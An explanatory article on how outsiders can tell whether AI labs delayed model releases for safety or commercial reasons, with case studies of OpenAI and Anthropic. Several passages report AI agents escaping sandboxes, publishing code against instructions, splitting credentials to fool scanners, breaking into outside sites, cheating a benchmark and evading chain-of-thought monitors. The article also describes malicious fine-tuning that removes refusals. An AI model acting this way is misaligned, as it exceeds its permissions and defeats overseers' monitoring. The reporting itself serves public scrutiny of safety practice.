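# How to judge whether an AI lab delayed a release for safety or for commercial reasons

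## What a release delay is and what can cause one

A release delay is a decision to postpone a planned step in making or selling an AI model. The best-known AI companies, or labs, that face such decisions are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. In 2019 OpenAI declined to publish the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, saying it was too dangerous. Labs have since cited safety several times when holding models back, and critics have answered that the real cause was a weak product, a chip shortage, a legal problem or a wish for attention. The dispute revived in late 2026, when OpenAI said on September 28 that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic said on November 30 that it had put off training its next model.

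Withholding a model means deciding not to offer it to the public once it is finished, whether or not there is a later release date. This differs from a delay, but one can turn into the other. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to Anthropic, the company called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public in April 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the hold had lasted from February to June, which makes it a delay of about four months.

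### From pretraining to general release

A model passes through several steps before anyone can buy it, and a company can delay any of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, describes the usual order but cautions that the steps often overlap.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from large amounts of text, images and other data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The chips and data centres that a lab needs to train models, and later to answer customers' requests, are called compute. Anthropic's November 30 announcement was about this stage. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

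Developers then tune the pretrained model, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They alternate tuning with testing until the results satisfy them. This work has no natural end date, so an extra month may be a delay or just the time the job takes. OpenAI did announce a delay at this stage. In July 2026 its AI agents, models that act on their own through software tools, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused certain training for two weeks afterwards to harden the systems that training runs on. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a big one on August 28.

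Next, labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A model may therefore already be in use while the public has no access to it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes calling a model "internally deployed" if it does privileged tasks within a lab, and "unreleased" if only the developer, or almost only the developer, can access it. A company can also delay some or all internal use. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained frontier model help with research on more capable successors, but allows safety work with the model during that time.

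In a staged release, the lab gives access to a few chosen users and widens it later. According to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), this gives the lab time to find faults before they do as much harm. GPT-2 was released this way, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records four versions of increasing size over nine months. The largest came out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). That paper also recommends recording four dates for each model: when the company announces it, when customers can use it on the company's servers, when anyone can download it, and when a given kind of user can actually run it. The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to online users at once and published the downloadable version eleven days later, but its guidance recommends at least 64 specialised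 chips to run it, so the release date depended on the kind of user.

General release makes the model available to any paying customer. OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before this step. Anthropic has also held some models back from general release, and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* rightly treats that hold as separate from the pretraining delay, since it lasts until the company's systems for detecting misuse improve. The Scripps News headline says Anthropic is "pausing the release" of models, while the article notes that the company went on releasing new ones. Both are accurate because they refer to different models and different steps.

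### Five families of reasons

A lab delays a release for safety when it fears that the model or its training could do harm. GPT-6.1 Astra is a clear recent example, by OpenAI's account. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against its unauthorised behaviour. Safety testing can also delay a release before anyone finds a fault. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, cites guidance that outside testers need at least 20 business days for most serious risks, and notes that METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025.

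A lab may delay a release because of product quality problems, which make a model a poor purchase without making it dangerous. Well-documented cases are hard to find because few companies publicize them. As a hypothetical example, a lab might find that its new model writes worse code than the model it is meant to replace, and spend two more months tuning it.

The third family of causes is a shortage of compute. If a data centre opens late, a lab may have a finished model but too few chips to serve it to millions of customers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports related forecasts from interviews, though none describes a particular delay. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected public release. One thought a lab would hold back its largest model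 because selling it would not be profitable and because rivals could copy its abilities by training on its answers. The lab would use it to train cheaper models and sell those.

Legal risk or a government order can also stop a release. A court could, for example, forbid a lab to sell a model until the court rules on whether the lab trained it on pirated books. Neither cause seems to explain why OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

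The last possible cause is publicity or financial timing, where the company gains from the delay itself or from news of it. Tech Trenches accuses Anthropic of this, noting that its shares began trading on November 19, eleven days before the announcement. The author says that all of the company's 2026 warnings fell close to a product launch or a financing event, but concedes that he cannot prove anyone timed them.

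Publicity differs from the other four categories. A fault, a chip shortage or a court order explains why a step could not go ahead on the day, while a wish for attention more often explains why the company announced the delay. A lab can delay for a sound safety reason and then seek as much good press from the delay as it can, so proof that it sought press would not disprove the safety reason. The other categories also overlap. A lab that fears lawsuits over harm done with its model has a reason that is partly legal and partly about safety, which can be classified by asking whether the lab would still have waited if nobody could sue.

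### Why outsiders cannot see the reason

The company holds the test results, schedules and meeting minutes that could show why it delayed a release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that labs use test results to decide, among other things, whether to delay a model, and that they publish those results with little detail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know little about how most advanced models are developed and tested, and least about the ones in internal use. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also hides the reasons for a delay.

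The company's word may be the only evidence that a delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It still believes that the company moved something, because Anthropic also disclosed a delay in its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But even if the date did move, any of the five families of causes could explain it.

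Companies also gain from being thought careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because they knew of some responsible practice at the company, and that customers and the media sometimes respond in the same way. He welcomes this because rivals then copy the practice, but it also gives any lab a motive to attribute a delay to caution when the cause was more mundane. Labs can also face pressure to sound less worried. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* mentions that some of Anthropic's investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another found them credible.

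The commentator TheZvi offers probably the fairest description of Anthropic's record in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: the company sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious from outside.

### Existence, cause and effect

People who argue about a delay tend to run together three questions:

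- Did a safety concern exist?
- Was it the decisive reason, meaning a reason without which the delay would not have happened?
- Did the delay make anyone safer?

Whether a lab found evidence of danger, whether that evidence caused the delay, and whether the delay protected anyone are separate questions. A lab may have alarming test results but delay because a data centre is late. It may also delay out of sincere concern for safety and protect nobody. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a capable model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers during training or internal use, which a later public launch would not prevent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* adds that any protection from waiting is shorter when a rival has a comparable model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further, arguing that a wide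 gap between what labs use and what the public can use makes it more likely that AI advances faster than society can understand it.

A delay can also do good that nobody intended. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a contest between a defender, who repairs software, and an attacker, who breaks into it. If the lab gives its newest model to the defender first, the attacker stays one generation behind, and the frequency of attacks falls from 0.34 to 0.26 in the paper's calibration. Both figures are theoretical and not based on observed attacks. The gain comes from the gap between the two sides' tools and doesn't depend on the lab's motive. A lab that had only enough chips to serve a handful of security firms at first would create the same gap.

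### When two reasons are each enough

The question about the decisive reason is the hard one, because answering it means judging what the lab would have done without that reason. A hypothetical case illustrates another difficulty.

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on March 3. In February its testers find that the model gives real help to people who write malicious software. Under the lab's safety framework, its published rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards, the lab must first build a better misuse classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks dangerous requests. That will take until April 14. In the same week as the testers' finding, a supplier warns that the chips for serving the model will not arrive until April 14. The lab announces a six-week delay and gives safety as the reason.

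A release delay can have two causes that are each sufficient by themselves. Suppose a lab would have released a model on March 3 but had to wait for both chips and a safety classifier. If we test each cause by asking whether the model would have come out on time without it, neither passes, because the other would still have delayed the release. A critic who learns about the chip shortage will be wrong to call the lab's safety announcement a lie, since the safety concern was real and enough to cause the delay. A defender will also be wrong to say the test report proves that the delay happened because of safety, since the lab would have had to wait for chips anyway.

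It helps to consider each stretch of the delay separately. If the classifier takes until May 12 but the chips still arrive on April 14, safety is decisive for only the last four weeks of the ten-week delay.

Two reasons can also combine to cause a delay that neither would have caused alone. For example, a launch plan might have one spare week, while a safety fix and a fault in the model's coding each need a week of work from the same engineers. Doing both jobs delays the launch by a week, but either one alone would have fit into the spare week. Both reasons are therefore decisive, and the delay has no single "real reason".

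### What makes evidence useful

Outsiders cannot observe the reason for a delay, so they have to infer it from what the company does and says. Evidence helps only if it is diagnostic, meaning more probable under one explanation than under another.

Most press statements are weak evidence of why a lab delayed a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to "hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". A lab with a real safety concern would say something like that, but very probably so would a lab whose model wrote bad code, because the statement makes the company look good and outsiders can't check it. It is still slight evidence of a safety concern, since some labs with a bad model would admit as much, but it should hardly change the mind of anyone who already had an opinion.

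Evidence about a delay distinguishes between particular explanations, so an assessment has to name them. If a lab delays its new model and in the same month tightens customers' usage limits on its old ones, this favours a chip shortage over a safety concern, because a shortage makes such limits likely and a concern about the new model gives no reason for them. The limits don't help separate a safety concern from poor quality, because neither would lead a lab to ration its older models. Evidence that the lab had barred its own engineers from the new model would help, since this is expected if the lab feared the model's behaviour and strange if the model was merely mediocre.

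We also have to say which question a piece of evidence bears on. In the invented case, a leaked copy of the testers' report would show that the concern existed. It wouldn't help identify the decisive reason for the delay, since the testers would have written the same report whether or not the chips were late. If the chips arrived early, on March 31, and the lab still waited for the classifier until April 14, that would be far more informative about the decisive reason.

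## Establishing what was delayed, and from which date

Asking why a lab delayed a model makes sense only once somebody has shown that it did. An outsider can do this in four steps:

1. Name the step that moved: pretraining, tuning, internal use or general release.
2. Find the baseline date, the date on which that step would have happened without the delay.
3. Grade the source of that date.
4. Write down who first disclosed the delay, and when.

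The fourth step affects how much weight the other steps deserve. If a company announces a delay before the deadline, later events can contradict its explanation, whereas a company that first mentions the delay once it is over already knows how things turned out.

### Grading the baseline date

| Strength | Where the date comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The company promised it in public beforehand | The promise may be vague or unrealistic |
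| Fair | Somebody leaked it before the delay | The source may know only one of several internal targets |
| Weak | The company first gave it when announcing the delay, or later | The company can choose the date that makes the delay look as long as it likes |
| None | Nobody has given a date | There is only a gap between two events |

A public promise ranks highest because the company made it before there was a delay to explain. The October date for GPT-6.1 Astra became public through a leak, so it belongs in the second row. Anthropic's undisclosed November date for pretraining belongs in the third.

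Even a well-sourced target date is not quite a baseline. A team that sets a date it has a one-in-five chance of meeting will usually be late without anyone having decided to delay. When a release slips twice, each postponement needs its own baseline, the date in force just before that decision. Otherwise, delay caused by the first reason would be attributed to the second.

### OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025

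Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on March 31, 2025 that the company would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, meaning that anyone could download and run the trained model. He repeated the promise at the TED conference and before the US Senate, according to ASCII.jp (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that the first target was the end of June.

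Altman moved that target on June 10. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025) reproduces the post in which he told people to expect the model "later this summer but not june", because the research team had done "something unexpected and quite amazing". He did not say what it was. This first postponement is easy to establish because the delayed step was the public release, the original target was public, and the company disclosed the change 20 days before the deadline.

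The original date is harder to establish for the second postponement. By July 10 the press had reported a coming launch. Two days later Altman wrote that the company had planned to release the model "next week" but needed time "to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas". He gave no new date. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) and BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* both show that the July date began as a rumour and became official only in the post that withdrew it. That puts it between the second and third rows of the table. It is better than a date supplied only by the company, because the rumours came first and Altman can't have made it up afterwards to suit his explanation.

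OpenAI released the model as gpt-oss on August 5 (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss*, 2025). If "next week" meant July 14 to 18, the second delay lasted 18 to 22 days. Measured from the end of June, the model was 36 days late, but the research result accounts for about the first two weeks, so safety testing can't explain the whole delay. The release still met the June promise of "later this summer". Without the rumours and Altman's post, nobody outside the company would have known about the second delay.

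OpenAI's explanation in July was also more mixed than the headlines suggested. Aidan Clark, who led the project, wrote that OpenAI wanted a model "we're proud of along every axis", which covers quality as well as safety. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety* (2025) notes that Moonshot had released its open model, Kimi K2, only hours before. So there was a second possible explanation from the start, that OpenAI wanted more time to make its model better than the competition.

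### What OpenAI did in those three weeks

The fullest account of the safety work is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). A company cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, and anyone can then fine-tune the model (train it further) for harmful purposes, so the researchers did this themselves first. They rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology problems with a web browser, and another on exercises in breaking into computer systems.

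Wallace and colleagues compared an altered version of gpt-oss with o3, a model that OpenAI does not offer for download. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests, but did worse on the others and in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues write that these findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

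They don't say which tests OpenAI added after July 12, so an outsider has to date the work from clues.

The release of Kimi K2 is the best clue to which testing happened during the delay. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, finished evaluating gpt-oss before Kimi K2 came out. OpenAI then ran its own comparison with Kimi K2 and another Chinese model, Qwen 3 Thinking, both of which had appeared "partway through our process", according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Kimi K2 had been released only hours before Altman posted, so this comparison must fall almost entirely within the delay. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, partly because the two rivals already did about as well. So some of the reassurance came from models other companies released while OpenAI was waiting.

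A second clue is the outside review. METR (2025) and other reviewers first saw results from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, and OpenAI ran the malicious fine-tuning on gpt-oss after hearing their comments. The changes that followed included a new test built from laboratory protocols that experts had used themselves and that were not available online. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, accepting only those it could carry out within 14 business days. Altman's post came 16 working days before the release, so this work could have fit within the delay. But METR gives no dates for its review, and OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) only calls it a "multi-week process". The review may have caused the delay, filled part of it or ended before it began. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference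 to differences between an earlier draft of the safety paper and the published one. METR says this did not alter its conclusions, but comparing the drafts would help outsiders date the work.

Testing began before the July announcement, which is consistent with Altman calling the tests "additional". Wallace and colleagues consulted sources for their cybersecurity exercises on May 16, before the June postponement, and another on August 1, four days before release. They tested a near-final version of the model, which they describe as similar in ability to the released one. OpenAI was therefore still finishing the model during at least some of the testing, and may have been doing ordinary product work at the same time.

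Together, the clues support part of Altman's explanation. OpenAI did substantial safety testing, some of it in the weeks he said it needed. But the clues don't show that the model would have come out in mid-July if that testing had been unnecessary.

### GPT-4 and the gap without a date

GPT-4 had a much longer interval between the end of training and release. OpenAI released it in March 2023 and states in its system card, the report that a developer publishes on a model's abilities, tests and risks, that training finished in August 2022. With no baseline from which to measure a delay, those seven months can't be assumed to be a safety delay.

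But some gap before release is normal, since tuning and testing take time. If OpenAI had always planned to launch in March, the seven months were part of the schedule. If it had planned to launch in November and then changed its mind, it delayed the release by four months. The public record is consistent with both possibilities. An unusually long gap compared with OpenAI's other models would suggest that something took more time than normal, but it would not show that anyone had moved a date.

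OpenAI described its work during the gap in the system card. It wrote that it had been working on the model and the release plan "since early August to prepare for a safer launch", and it listed tests, changes to the model such as training it to refuse certain requests, and monitoring of how people used it. Outside specialists tried to make the model misbehave, according to the technical report (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI also trained new misuse classifiers, and it judged the launch version significantly safer than the early one in the respects it had worked on.

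There is no good reason to doubt that OpenAI did this work, but its description would fit a gap of any length. If it had launched in August 2023, it could have written the same sentences about twelve months. OpenAI has also given different figures for the period. It spoke of eight months of safety research, but in its launch statement, as quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, it described "6 months iteratively aligning GPT-4". In the same statement, it credited those six months with improving factual accuracy, obedience to instructions and refusals. Customers would pay for the first two, so much of the work counts as product improvement as much as safety work.

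### A pause that was already over

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended a model's internal use and since restored it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model, which can work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. During limited use by staff, it took actions that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. In one case, it was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then published code on GitHub. In another, it split a login credential in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

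OpenAI then paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. It then let a limited group of staff use the model again.

This record is thin when judged by the four steps. OpenAI interrupted internal use that had already begun, rather than postponing its start. The company gave no start date for the pause and said only that access had returned "several weeks ago", so outsiders can't work out how long it lasted. The only source is the company's own account, given afterwards.

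Outsiders can date one of the incidents without relying on OpenAI, though. The code on GitHub was a public submission to a contest, GitHub dates such submissions, and other contestants used the code in their own entries. If this incident was one of those that led to the pause, the pause began after that day. This is good evidence that the safety concern existed, but much weaker evidence of how long OpenAI acted on it.

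### Model 2, which had no planned release

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an internal model called Model 2 that is more capable than its Mythos 5. Staff use it heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic has no current plans to release it externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models it trains but doesn't intend to release. TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) adds that the company described a second such model, Model 1, which it did not expect to be widely used.

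If Anthropic's account is right, no planned step was postponed, so there was no delay. But the OECD's public AI incident monitor, which uses machine-written summaries, reports in *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) that Anthropic withheld Model 2 "due to increased concerns over AI misalignment and cybersecurity risks". Anthropic did raise its estimate of those risks in its report, but the statements that Axios quotes don't give them as the reason for withholding the model. A researcher who used this database to list safety delays would therefore include a case that, by Anthropic's account, was not a delay.

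Anthropic's account could be incomplete. It may have planned to sell Model 2 and dropped the idea, and without an earlier promise or a leak, nobody outside the company could tell. The August statement is still worth recording because, if Anthropic later releases Model 2, it will be hard for anyone, including Anthropic, to claim that safety work delayed the model from a date in the summer of 2026.

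### The delays nobody announces

Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic publishes risk reports on a schedule. It publishes a system card when it releases a model, so a model that stays inside the company need not get one. Anthropic explains in its first risk report that these reports are part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and cover its systems more broadly. Most delays are not disclosed in scheduled reports like these, and a lab that misses an internal target nobody else knew about can say nothing.

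The known delays are therefore a sample that the labs have partly chosen, and a lab has more reason to announce a delay that makes it look careful than one that makes it look slow. Suppose a lab postpones 20 steps over two years, five for safety and 15 because of faults or late chips. It announces four of the five safety delays and three of the other 15. Although every announcement is true, outsiders see four safety delays out of seven and conclude that safety causes 57 percent of the lab's delays, when the true share is 25 percent.

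The sample does not favour every kind of safety delay, since some embarrass the lab. OpenAI presented its 2026 pause as a success for its gradual release of models, because staff noticed the problem, engineers fixed it and access returned. A lab that paused a model, failed to fix it and quietly switched it back on would have much less reason to publish a post. TheZvi credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing alarming things, but only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

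One partial remedy is to give extra weight to delays that a company could not have hidden because people were expecting a release by a promised date. The June 2025 postponement of OpenAI's open-weight model is one of these. Altman had to explain why the model would miss June, and he cited a research result, not safety. If OpenAI used safety as an all-purpose excuse, he could easily have cited it then, so the June explanation makes his July one a little more credible. The gain is small because an "amazing" result is also a flattering reason to be late.

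## Rules that compel a delay: safety thresholds, laws and government orders

Once an outsider knows which step moved and from what date, they can then check whether a rule required the move. The rule may come from the lab's own safety framework, a statute or a government order. A rule that existed before the delay is much better evidence than a reason the lab gives afterwards. For example, a lab that set a threshold in 2023 could not have known that it would want an excuse for a delay in August 2026.

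A safety framework best supports a lab's explanation for a delay when the lab published the threshold in advance, published test results showing that the model had reached it, and then held back the steps that the framework restricts. Suppose a framework requires better protection against theft before staff may use a model above some threshold. The lab reports that its new model is above the threshold and postpones the public launch by two months, but lets staff keep using the model as before. The lab has not delayed the step that the framework restricts, so something else probably explains the wait.

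A complete match shows that the lab had a sufficient safety reason to hold the model, provided the lab follows its own rules. The delay could still have had another cause, such as chips that would have been late anyway.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The level that matters here is Critical, which is one step above High. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

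- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On the night of August 6, 2026, after testing Astra for several days, it concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions.

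At the Critical level, the framework requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios reports that this required OpenAI to slow development until the safeguards were ready. The framework set no length for the delay, which lasted until OpenAI had built the safeguards and was satisfied with them.

OpenAI's actions fit the rule well. It restricted its own engineers, as the framework required, and a mediocre model would not have been a reason to do that. It also acted when it only suspected that the model had crossed the threshold.

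The published test evidence was weak at first because the August 7 announcement contained no figures. OpenAI published them on September 1, when it formally designated Astra as Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

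These results are alarming, but OpenAI still had to judge whether they met the definition. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the examples OpenAI published concern browser software and one operating system. OpenAI chose the cautious reading, but a lab in a hurry could have rated the model High on the same results.

### What the threshold explains and what it doesn't

During its August slowdown, OpenAI stopped several kinds of work for different reasons, though news reports often treated the slowdown as a single pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, and the September 1 post make it possible to tell these stoppages apart.

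| Work that OpenAI stopped | Trigger | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access | Break-in at Hugging Face in July | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Mainly the break-in | After two weeks |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The break-in and the early results on Astra | August 28 |
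| Astra work below the stricter security standard | Possible Critical rating, August 7 | Case by case, as each job moved to secure systems |

Only the last row follows directly from the threshold. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI had started to slow down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton of OpenAI's technical staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios. So if Astra's scores had come back lower, OpenAI would still have paused a good deal of training. This is consistent with the safety explanation, because a break-in is also a safety reason, but it means the framework did not force the whole slowdown.

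OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release", but it had never announced a release date, so the length of the release delay is unknown. Axios described the timing as unclear on August 7. Outsiders can say only that Astra came out 27 days after the announcement.

When OpenAI released Astra on September 3, most customers got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work. A small group of testers got the full abilities, which OpenAI planned to extend to more defenders through its Daybreak programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could also interrupt harmless tasks, including ones unrelated to security. The release again matches the rule, since OpenAI held back the dangerous ability and sold the rest.

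It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did.

However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. One of the new protections is a program that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and stops the model if that reasoning looks suspicious. Astra is less likely to put incriminating material there, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI replied that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall, and that the evasion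 came mostly from tests that asked for it. That argument is reasonable, but OpenAI both made it and judged it before releasing the model. A written threshold is good evidence of why a hold began but weaker evidence of why it ended, because the lab decides when its safeguards are sufficient.

### The September pause

OpenAI stopped training again on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* summarises the company's report. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web with no live internet access. When its search tool returned nothing useful, it tried and failed to reach other search engines. It then guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It also found a gap in the filter that handles internet addresses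 and used it to reach a public chatbot.

OpenAI stopped that training run. It then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The company said it would resume only after it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had attacked its own systems to look for other gaps.

Press reports disagreed on what triggered the pause. KQED's headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, connects it to a different set of incidents. In its own report, which is the better source here, OpenAI gives the internet gap as the reason. The other incidents may have made the company more nervous, but it did not cite them in the sentence announcing the pause.

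The wider pause may have been shorter than the reported 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says OpenAI resumed training on October 1, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20, the day of the incident. But OpenAI wrote that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently" decided to pause everything else. IANS reported the wider pause on September 27, so it lasted between four and 11 days.

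Nobody outside OpenAI could have measured the pause at the time, because the company did not disclose the restart until October 23, 22 days after it happened (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Anyone who wrote about the pause in mid-October would have thought it was still going on.

No published threshold required a pause this wide. In its August 18 post, OpenAI had set a rule for single runs, under which staff should stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a monitor's alarm is false. That would cover the run that reached the chatbot, if the monitors caught it, but it gives no reason to stop the others. OpenAI explained that its safety case, the written argument for why the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that turned out to be false, the argument no longer supported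 any run that relied on the same filter.

The September pause lacks the strongest kind of evidence, a threshold with a required response, but OpenAI did state a condition for ending the pause while it was still on, which is almost as useful. OpenAI's next steps fit that condition. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of the training environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited connection to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the weaknesses and resumed training with internet access blocked altogether. It would be odd for the remedy to fit the stated problem so closely if the company had paused for an unrelated reason.

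The evidence that the repairs worked comes from OpenAI. In a trial review earlier in the year, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, had found separate flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

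### Rules that the company can rewrite

A company writes its own safety framework and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework on August 18. That was eleven days after OpenAI invoked the framework to hold Astra and two weeks before it used the framework to approve the release. OpenAI said it wanted to add protections throughout training, and the practices it announced that day were stricter than its old ones. There is no sign that it loosened the rule to release Astra. But an outsider who wants to check a later claim that "our framework required this" needs a saved copy of the version in force on the day.

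The company also decides which events to disclose. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026, in a sequence much like the later attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI paused work after the Hugging Face attack and published its reasons, but it has not announced any pause after the wiki incident. If a safety rule determines when the company pauses, similar events should lead to similar responses, but outsiders can't test that when they see only some of the events.

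The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* cites a precedent for OpenAI following its framework, when the company tightened its controls over biology. OpenAI's own account dates the episode to June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. It lists more testing, outside experts and better security but doesn't mention a delay, which makes the precedent weaker than it sounds. Adding safeguards while keeping to a schedule is much easier than missing the schedule, so The Next Web is right that commercial pressure is the real test of whether OpenAI will follow its framework.

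In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. Anthropic now warns in the policy that if one developer pauses to add protections while others continue without them, this "could result in a world that is less safe".

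Anthropic's reasoning assumes that rivals would keep going if it paused, and that their models would have weaker safeguards than the ones Anthropic would have built. If both assumptions hold, a pause by a careful company gives the lead to careless ones, and the public uses models with weaker protections. Anthropic says its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic argued a pause was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report it had just published.

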